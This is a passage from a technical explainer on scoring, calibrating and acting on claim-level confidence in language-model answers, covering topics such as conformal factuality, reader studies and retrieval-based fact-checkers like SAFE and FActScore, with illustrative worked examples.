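For a user of a closed model, claim-response entailment with five new answers is the best default. It needs six generations, and the entailment model is small enough to run on the user's own hardware. Asking the model to state its confidence is cheaper but usually less accurate. Another option is to score sentences with five new answers, which takes five generations and about 25 checks. The user can also save money by scoring only the answers that someone will act on.

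The operator of an open-weight model should first try a linear probe or a released uncertainty head, because either adds little computation per answer. CCP is a reasonable substitute if no suitable labels exist. The operator can then resample only the answers in which the probe finds likely errors. If the probe flags one answer in five and each flagged answer needs six extra generations, the average is 1.2 extra generations per answer. However, resampling then cannot catch errors in answers the probe fails to flag.

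A developer who can train the model has the same options, and trying a probe first still takes fewer resources. Training the model to write its own scores suits a service that handles many answers and has to show scores immediately. DPO is less demanding than GRPO because the developer can prepare all the labelled pairs in advance, whereas GRPO needs a fact-checking model throughout training. CURE gives finer scores than LoVeC, but the model has to list and score its claims before the reader gets the answer.

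## Turning scores into probabilities, warnings and edits

A score can rank claims well and still be wrong as a probability. Few of the claim-level scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested had an ECE (the average gap between scores and accuracy) below 0.1, and three of the graph-based scores consistently had an ECE above 0.6. Because models leave out many true details, a claim that appears in only 40% of new answers may have a 70% chance of being true. To show readers a meaningful percentage, a developer has to use labelled claims to measure how often claims with a given score are true.

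### Fitting a mapping on labelled claims

*Histogram binning* groups labelled claims by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of claims there that are true. *Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve instead:

p = σ(a + b × s)

Here s is the raw score, p is the calibrated probability, and σ is the function from the probe formula. The fitting program finds the values of a and b that minimise the logarithmic penalty on the labelled claims.

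Suppose a developer has 200 labelled claims, of which 144 are true. The best-fitting curve is p = σ(−0.8 + 3.6s), and the last column applies it to the average score in each bin:

| Raw score | Claims | True | Average raw score | After binning | After logistic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 40 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
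| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 57 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The raw scores are too low in every bin, and their expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.17. For a new claim with a raw score of 0.55, binning gives a probability of 0.70 and the curve gives 0.76.

Binning assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, but each bin needs many claims. A share of 0.70 based on 30 claims has a margin of error of about 0.16. Logistic scaling needs less data because it fits only two numbers using all the claims, but it will be wrong where the true relationship doesn't follow its curve.

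Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, compared binning with logistic scaling on biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote of 8,541 people. They applied both methods to scores from resampling, P(True) and stated confidence. Logistic scaling left a smaller calibration error than binning in all six combinations of model and score type. For Llama 2, the typical gap between resampling scores and accuracy (the square root of the average squared gap) was 57 percentage points before calibration, 9 after binning and 1.5 after logistic scaling.

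Poor raw calibration is a weak reason to reject a signal. Before calibration, resampling had the worst calibration error of the three signals for both models, but after logistic scaling it had the best Brier score for both. For Llama 2, the Brier scores after scaling were 0.152 for resampling, 0.157 for P(True) and 0.161 for stated confidence.

The claims used for fitting must come from different answers than the claims used for testing, because claims in one answer share a subject and one error can lead to others. If half the claims about Ilse Vermaas went into each set, the test would partly measure how well the mapping fits an answer already used to fit it. A repeated claim could also end up in both sets. Liu and Wu avoided this by splitting their data by person. Related claims also provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would. At 25 claims per answer, the 200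 claims in the example would come from only eight answers, and one unusually bad answer could shift the estimate for a whole bin.

### Why binning harms the ranking

On the SALT benchmark, Amit and colleagues found that binning gave the lowest ECE of the methods they tried but lowered the AUROC. Binning can lower the AUROC because it gives every claim in a bin the same probability, which erases any useful order among them.

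In the Vermaas biography, for example, the top bin of width 0.2 contains two true claims, scored 0.95 and 0.90, and the false claim about Utrecht, scored 0.85. The raw scores rank both true claims above the false one. Binning gives all three the same score, so each of the two pairs of a true and a false claim counts as half correct in the AUROC. If the bins stay in order, the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

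Ties within a bin are harmful only if the raw scores rank that bin's claims better than chance. Narrower bins produce fewer ties, but each contains fewer labelled claims, so a bin with higher scores can by chance get a lower probability than a bin with lower scores.

The two other methods in the SALT comparison keep the order but use no labels. One stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, and the other standardises them by their mean and spread before applying σ. Neither can adjust the scores to match how often claims are true, so binning's lower ECE isn't surprising. Logistic scaling fitted to labels, which the study didn't include, keeps the order whenever b is positive. This and the results from Liu and Wu make it the better default. A developer who prefers binning can display the binned probability but sort claims by their raw scores.

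### Groups with different error rates

Scores can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every group of subjects. Liu and Wu suggest that biographies of local politicians may contain more errors than those of national leaders. Suppose that claims scored 0.80 are true 95% of the time for national leaders and 65% of the time for local politicians. If half the claims are about each group, 80% are true overall, which matches the score, even though the score is 15 points too low for national leaders and 15 points too high for local politicians.

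To measure this, Liu and Wu sorted people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes from the Wikidata database, such as sex, used singly and in pairs. After logistic scaling of Llama 2's resampling scores, the squared calibration error in the worst group was about 263 times the error for the whole dataset. The typical gap between predicted probability and accuracy was 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group. Chance probably accounts for some of this difference, because the worst of 77 groups will tend to show a large error even when the scores are well calibrated.

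The remedy, *multicalibration*, adjusts the scores for each group as well as overall. The logistic version adds a term for each group:

p = σ(a + b × s + Σ_g c_g × g(x))

where g(x) is 1 if the claim belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and c_g is the fitted correction for that group. This reduced the gap in the worst group from 24 points to 8, and slightly improved calibration overall. The binning version repeatedly finds the combination of bin and group with the largest error, weighted by its size, and shifts the scores there until the fit stops improving. Both versions correct only the groups that a developer has thought of and has labels for. For factual answers, the fame of the subject would be a sensible attribute to try.

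### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A calibrated probability shows when a warning is worth its cost. Let M be the cost of a missed error, meaning a false claim without a warning, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning a warning on a true claim. For a claim with probability p of being true, staying silent has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, and warning has an expected cost of p × F. A warning is therefore worthwhile when

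p < M / (M + F)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a missed error is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. In the earlier example, a calibrated probability of 0.75 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.53 on the logistic curve. With binning, a threshold of 0.75 means warning about claims in the three lowest bins, which are those scored below 0.6.

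The 200 labelled claims confirm this choice. The table counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed error as 3:

| Warn about raw scores | False alarms | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 | 168 |
| Below 0.2 | 16 | 32 | 112 |
| Below 0.4 | 34 | 20 | 94 |
| Below 0.6 | 55 | 11 | 88 |
| Below 0.8 | 87 | 3 | 96 |
| All | 144 | 0 | 144 |

Trying several thresholds like this works even without calibration, provided M and F are the same for every claim. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when M and F vary. A medical service might set M to 19 times F for a drug dose, and so warn when the probability is below 0.95, but set them equal for a historical aside and warn below 0.50.

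Deleting a true claim usually does more harm than adding an unnecessary warning, so deletion needs a lower probability threshold. A system could delete claims below 0.50 and add warnings to those between 0.50 and 0.75.

### Removing doubtful claims

To edit an answer, a system can drop the claims that score below a threshold and have a language model write a new answer from the rest. The rewrite takes one extra generation. Bouchard and colleagues tested the filtering step on biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dropping the lower-scored half of the claims raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90.

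Filtering also removes true claims. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were true before filtering. About 45 of the 50 that remained were true, so filtering removed about 23 of the 28 false claims but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. The true claims it removes are also likely to be the more interesting ones, since resampling gives its lowest scores to details that a model rarely mentions.

Rebuilding the text can introduce errors if the model adds a connection between two claims or changes their meaning. A developer can split the new answer into claims again and use an entailment model to check that the retained claims imply everything in it.

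Even if 90% of the claims left after filtering are true on average, most answers may still contain an error. If an answer keeps 12 claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 12 are true is only 28%. The real chance is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

*Conformal factuality* sets the threshold so that a chosen share of edited answers contain no false claims at all. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, based it on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a guarantee by testing it on past cases. The procedure has four steps:

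1. Collect answers to n prompts, split them into claims, score the claims and label each one true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. Keeping only claims above this score would have removed every error from that answer. If the answer has no false claims, record 0.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
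4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and merge them into a text.

Suppose the recorded scores for nine answers are 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86. With α = 0.20, k is 10 × 0.80 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. This threshold removes the false claim about the medal from the Vermaas biography, but it also removes the true claim about the mosses and keeps the false claim about Utrecht, which scored 0.85. The edited biography still contains an error, so it is one of the failures that α allows for.

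The proof relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new prompt and the n earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The highest false score in the new answer is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the recorded scores. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth recorded score, in which case the threshold removes every false claim. In general, the chance that the edited answer has no false claims is at least 1 − α.

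This probability is an average over possible sets of labelled prompts and over new prompts of the same kind. Answers about obscure people may fail far more often than average, so an answer about Vermaas may have much less than an 80% chance of being free of errors. If users start asking about different subjects, or the developer changes the model, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only errors that the labelling would detect, and it assumes that merging the claims doesn't change their meaning.

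The guarantee doesn't require calibrated or even useful scores. It would hold even with random scores, but the system would have to remove far more of the text, and an empty answer counts as a success. Ranking claims well lets a system keep more of them.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. The best score for a claim was the number of new answers, out of five, that repeated it. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, while roughly half the claims remained. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method kept the claims about his career but removed his date and place of birth and a claim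 about award nominations.

The researchers repeatedly split each dataset in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The average success rate closely matched the target, but the rate for a single split had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this spread comes from testing on only 25 answers, but a threshold based on so few examples can also be too high or too low by chance.

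Later work has focused on the errors within groups that an average can hide. Liu and Wu found almost no error in the overall success rate, but the rates within their 77 groups missed the target by an average of up to 10 points. Setting thresholds by group reduced these errors, though the improvement was smaller than for calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Cherian and colleagues (2024) with guarantees that hold across subgroups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee for each group separately, but a group's guarantee still holds only on average over its prompts.

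Removing a claim can also leave others without the context they need. If an answer loses the claim that Ada Corwin was born in Tulsa, a later statement that she "returned" to Oklahoma no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Does editing hide the doubt?

Jiang and colleagues proposed removing doubtful claims from an answer and rewriting it. Bouchard and colleagues object that the new text, though more accurate, lacks the doubtful claims that might have put a reader on guard, so readers may rely too heavily on the errors that remain. Their software therefore returns both the original and edited answers, the score of every claim, a note of which claims it kept, and the overall confidence before and after editing.

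This preserves the information for a developer or a careful reader, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the edited text. A short note such as "two uncertain claims about her education removed" would at least show where something is missing. The alternative is to leave the text alone and mark the doubtful parts, which works only if people respond usefully to the marks.

### How readers respond to warnings

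Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how people respond to uncertainty displays at different levels of detail. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes–no medical questions with the help of prepared answers by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four conditions:

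- No uncertainty display.
- One score for the whole answer, shown as a bar.
- A score for each reasoning step, in a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the token probability was lower.

The table shows the averages estimated by the researchers' statistical models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from having no display.

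| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32%* | 25%* | 65% |
| Words | 73%* | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Word shading made people agree with the AI more often, with no evidence that this effect depended on whether the AI was right. Scores for reasoning steps led people to check outside sources less, perhaps because they treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Those scores and the single score for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, while word shading did not. In written comments, some participants said the shading helped them see what needed checking,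 and others called it "visual noise".

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in their pictures and in the source of their scores. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two came from the model's stated confidence. To reflect current systems, the researchers did not calibrate the scores further against labelled answers, so more accurate scores might have helped more. None of the displays showed separate factual claims, although the one for reasoning steps comes close.

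The results are still a reason not to assume that more detailed scores make readers more careful. Developers should measure whether people check the flagged claims and correct more errors, as well as whether they like the display. A source link beside each flagged claim may help, since it gives readers a way to check the claim.

### Stopping while the model writes

Probes can score a name or date as soon as it appears, so a system can also act before the answer is finished. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know if any token's score passed a threshold.

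Without this rule, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. Out of 100 questions, that would leave at most about 12 correct answers instead of 24. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

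The same rule would work even worse on long answers, because each true detail is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of true details and its false alarms are independent, the system would stop 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) of answers that contain 20 names and dates, all of them true. To stop only one in ten of these answers, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of true details, and at such a strict threshold it would miss many more errors. In a long answer, it makes more sense to rewrite only the doubtful sentence, leave it out or attach a warning to it, and let the model continue.

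## Model confidence compared with looking the claim up

All the scores described so far come from a language model, either from the text it writes or from the numbers it computes. Retrieval-based verification instead checks each claim against documents found by search. It can catch an error that the model would repeat with complete confidence, but only if it finds the right document and correctly determines whether that document supports the claim.

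### From a claim to a verdict

For each claim, a checker writes a search query, fetches documents, and judges whether they support the claim. To check "Ilse Vermaas studied at Utrecht University", it might search for "Ilse Vermaas botanist education", find an archive page that lists her among Amsterdam's graduates, and reject the claim.

Min and colleagues' FActScore checks every claim against the subject's own page in a stored copy of English Wikipedia, so it needs no web search. It divides the page into passages of up to 256 tokens and retrieves five of them. A language model then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The verdict is whichever word the model gives the higher probability, or the word it writes if the probabilities aren't available.

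A single page often isn't enough to check a claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects this true claim because Flaherty's page doesn't name the director, although the film's page does.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. For each claim, a language model does the following:

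1. It rewrites the claim so that it makes sense by itself.
2. It decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question, and skips it if not.
3. It writes a query and reads the short extracts that Google returns. By default, it does this five times.
4. It judges whether the collected extracts support the claim.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 13 calls per claim, eight to the language model and five to the search engine. An answer with 25 claims could therefore need 325 calls.

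### Accuracy and cost

Zhao and colleagues compared both checkers with human judgements of 786 claims from biographies. Three people judged each claim with full internet access, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They also tested their own checker, BAFE, which looks at a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
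|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE did, despite running at most one search per claim. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that extra results could distract the model. They also suggest that a Wikipedia page gives more context than short extracts do.

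In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) checked 559 claims with several systems. One of these systems, SAFE, cost about 1.7 cents per claim with GPT-4o and 0.6 cents with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Newer systems save money by handling claims together. *VeriFastScore* (2025) gathers evidence for each sentence, then uses a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. EAVer groups claims about the same subject so that one search can cover several. EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 106.9 for SAFE.

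### Checking reports by models that search

Many models now search the web while they write, but their answers still need checking. In the 2023 tests by Min and colleagues, Wikipedia supported only 71.5% of the claims in biographies by Perplexity AI, a service that combines a language model with a search engine. Citations didn't help identify the errors, since they appeared about equally often in supported sentences (36.0%) and unsupported ones (37.6%).

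Long research reports are a harder test. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used 621 sentences from 15 reports by search agents, in fields such as public health and education. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
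| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE. The evidence for a sentence in a research report is often spread across a paper, and SAFE uses only short extracts. DeepFact-Eval summarises whole documents and runs follow-up queries on each one. This makes it much more accurate, but it costs $1.16 per sentence, or $29 for 25 sentences.

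The labels may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised them partly by reviewing its verdicts and evidence. However, experts would have produced poor labels without such help. They were right on only 60.8% of hidden test sentences from their own fields, compared with 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the agents' evidence.

### Errors that model confidence misses

Confidence scores can't expose a falsehood that the model has learned firmly, such as the claim about Utrecht if its training data repeated that error. Events after training cause the same problem. Suppose a model writes that Joost Maas, an invented official, directs the national herbarium. This was true when the model was trained, but Maas has since resigned. His resignation doesn't change the model, so its confidence in the claim stays the same. Fadeeva and colleagues cite both false training data and events after the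 cutoff as reasons for caution with CCP.

### Errors that search misses or creates

A search may find no support for a true claim. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web for evidence. Three were true, including one that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir.

The harm is greater when a checker treats missing evidence as proof of falsehood. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences in the research reports, and Huang and colleagues note that checkers of this kind often default to "unsupported" when a search fails. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when they used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims in a dataset they built for *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.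 Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels only about 40%, so people had to review those.

A third verdict lets a checker separate false claims from those it can't settle. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) can answer "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates citations in reports by 14 models, scores a claim 0 whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. That is reasonable for judging a citation, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false.

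A search can also find the wrong person. If a swimmer also named Ilse Vermaas won a royal medal, a checker could find an article about her and accept the false claim that the botanist won one. The tests by Gunjal and Durrett described earlier show that false claims often pass this way.

Even a page about the right subject can be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage stating that Sajid Nadiadwala won various awards for a first-time director for the film *Kick*, although a table listed only one. An outdated page could also confirm that Maas still runs the herbarium. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which tests checkers with misleading documents, calls documents from the wrong time a fundamental challenge. In one of its examples, GPT-4o judged a claim correctly when given five unrelated documents, but a single misleading document led it to the wrong verdict, even alongside supporting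 ones.

Search doesn't remove the influence of what the model learned in training, because a model still has to evaluate the evidence. In one example, a small Llama model marked as true the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute the error to a strong association between the name and the nationality.

Finding the right evidence still seems to be the larger problem. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by a ChatGPT-based checker and found that 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and 17% because other passages distracted the model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a search agent on 63 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. The agent was right on 47.6% with its own searches, and the same model was right on 87.3% when given the correct evidence.

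### Comparing the two directly

In the small test by Fadeeva and colleagues, which used 100 human-labelled claims by Vicuna 13B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FActScore had 0.72. CCP did slightly better even though it used no outside information and FActScore had access to Wikipedia.

Only about 30 of the claims were false, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 and the difference could easily be chance. The result may also not generalise, because the test covered one older model and very famous people, for whom a model's confidence may be unusually informative. FActScore used ChatGPT as its judge and could consult only Wikipedia, so the test shows little about a current agent that can search the web and read whole documents.

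The measure, AUROC, also favours CCP because FActScore returns only yes or no, so many pairs of a true and a false claim tie and earn half credit. For a yes-or-no checker, the AUROC equals the average of the share of true claims it accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. With an AUROC of 0.72 and the reported accuracy of 77%, FActScore must have accepted about 85% of the true claims and rejected about 59% of the false ones. A checker that gave graded scores could also rank the claims within the accepted and rejected groups. *FactReasoner* (2025) takes a step in this direction by calculating probabilities from the logical relations between claims and retrieved texts.

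In an earlier test, Min and colleagues found that a small Llama model was better at finding unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies when it read Wikipedia passages than when it compared the claims with resampled answers. Its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 62% with the passages and 48% with the resampled answers. But the human annotators also used Wikipedia to label the claims, which gives a Wikipedia-based checker an advantage, and rejecting every claim would have scored 58%.

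Later studies have mostly compared search with a model's unaided verdict rather than with a confidence score. FIRE, the system designed by Xie and colleagues, lets the model choose between giving a verdict and searching. They also tested a version that couldn't search. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, including the F1 for finding false claims in three datasets:

| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost per claim |
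|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.7 cents |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.7 cents |
| FIRE without search | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.3 cents |

Searching helped on FacTool-QA but not on the other two datasets. Xie and colleagues suggest that FacTool-QA contains rarer facts, while the others mostly cover common knowledge. Of 135 mistakes the researchers examined, 44 came from unclear claims or wrong labels in the datasets.

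The EAVer study reports more recent results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of claims labelled by people. GPT-4.1 without search had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims) of 70.7%, compared with 69.3% for FIRE, 64.6% for FActScore and 62.1% for SAFE, all using the same model. But GPT-4.1 without search accepted 61% of the false claims, compared with 48% for FIRE and 47% for FActScore. The systems were not all judged on the same claims, because each extracted its own and the test counted only those that matched a labelled claim.

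A strong model can match a simple search pipeline on well-known facts, while search is more useful for rare ones. A fairer comparison would score the same claims with resampling, a probe and a current search agent, and would have people with full web access label those claims.

### Sending only doubtful claims to search

A system can combine the two approaches by scoring every claim first and looking up only the doubtful ones. Suppose five of an answer's 25 claims are false, and four of those five are among the ten claims with the lowest confidence. If the system looks up those ten and judges them all correctly, it saves 15 lookups and misses one false claim. At SAFE's cost of 1.7 cents per claim, checking the answer costs 17 cents instead of about 42.

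Real checkers make mistakes, which can strengthen the case for looking up fewer claims. Suppose the checker accepts 85% of true claims and rejects 60% of false ones, roughly as FActScore did in the comparison with CCP:

| | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up all 25 claims | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Look up the ten lowest-scored claims | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

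Checking only the doubtful claims leaves slightly more errors in the answer, but it wrongly rejects far fewer true claims. Whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The remaining errors are in claims that received high confidence, such as the wrong university learned in training, the director who has since resigned, or the state that seems certain only because it fits the wrong city named earlier in the answer. A system can reduce these errors by always looking up claims that are likely to change, such as who holds an office, and claims that would do serious harm if false. Looking up a small random sample of the high-confidence claims would also help estimate how many of them are wrong.

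FIRE decides whether to search for each claim separately. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes a query, adds the results to its evidence and decides again, up to a fixed number of searches. On a development set of 631 claims, forcing GPT-4o mini to search at least once nearly doubled the search cost, from $0.44 to $0.83, but the F1 for false claims stayed at 0.67. Most of these claims didn't need a search. But 16 of the 135 mistakes that the researchers examined came from false information the model had learned, which is the kind of error this approach can leave unchecked.

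EAVer labels its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the whole group. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer ran 4.1 searches per answer with this rule and 7.7 without it. Its macro-F1 was 74.1% with the rule and 72.2% without it, and it accepted 36% of false claims either way.

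A model's confidence in a claim can be a poor guide to how well search will settle it. On another dataset, EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which lead to precise searches, while medium-confidence claims can seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

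Both systems use the confidence of the model that checks the claims, which may not be the model that wrote the answer. The results support using confidence to choose which claims to look up, but they don't show how well CCP, resampling or a probe would make that choice.

Other systems use similar rules. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, first judges claims by confidence to avoid unnecessary searches. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also varies how much the system searches. If the model is uncertain but its reasoning is consistent, the system runs one targeted search for the missing information. If the reasoning is also inconsistent, an agent searches repeatedly.

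Measuring confidence also takes computation. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) used a model's stated confidence to decide which questions needed documents. This reduced the number of retrieved passages by 20.4%, but asking for the model's confidence raised total token use by 28.2%. If searches use few resources, resampling would often use more than it saved. Token probabilities and probes suit this purpose better because they add little computation.

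### Confidence in answers written from documents

When a model writes from retrieved documents, whether the documents support a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a search returns a page that wrongly says Vermaas studied at Utrecht, and the model repeats it. The claim is *faithful*, meaning that the document supports it, but it is false. If the model correctly adds from memory that she catalogued mosses, which the page doesn't mention, that claim is true but unfaithful.

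Retrieved documents also change a model's confidence signals. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked at questions that models answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the average token probability in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Misleading documents can also make models confident in wrong answers. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 expressed wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading documents grew. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text could turn a model's right answers into wrong ones given with high certainty. In such cases, a high token probability may mean only that the claim matches the documents.

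The 2025 paper by Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues presents a method called FRANQ, which treats the two cases separately:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

A small model trained to compare texts estimates how well the documents support the claim. If they support it, the method uses the token probability of the claim with the documents in the prompt. If they don't, the claim probably came from the language model's memory, so the method removes the documents and computes the probability of the same words again. This takes one more pass through the language model but doesn't require it to generate new text. The method calibrates the two scores separately, using labelled claims that the documents support for the first and labelled claims that they don't support for the second.

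Suppose FRANQ produces these estimates for the two claims about Vermaas:

| Claim | P(faithful) | P(true) if faithful | P(true) if unfaithful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She studied at Utrecht University | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| She catalogued the mosses of the dunes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The claim about the mosses gets the higher score even though no document supports it. A checker that measured only faithfulness would give it the lower score. The researchers report that FRANQ detects factual errors in such answers more accurately than existing methods.

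However, FRANQ has no independent way to detect errors in a page. The token probability for a faithful claim can show that the model misread the page or chose the wrong name from it. But if the model copied a false statement exactly, that probability may be close to 1. Calibration can lower the scores of all faithful claims to match how often they are true, but it can't identify the ones that came from an incorrect page.

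Resampling has the same problem if every new answer uses the same documents, because each answer can repeat the page's error. Generating some answers without the documents would show whether the model's own knowledge disagrees with the page. If it does, or if the model knows little about the subject, the system needs a second source that didn't copy from the first.
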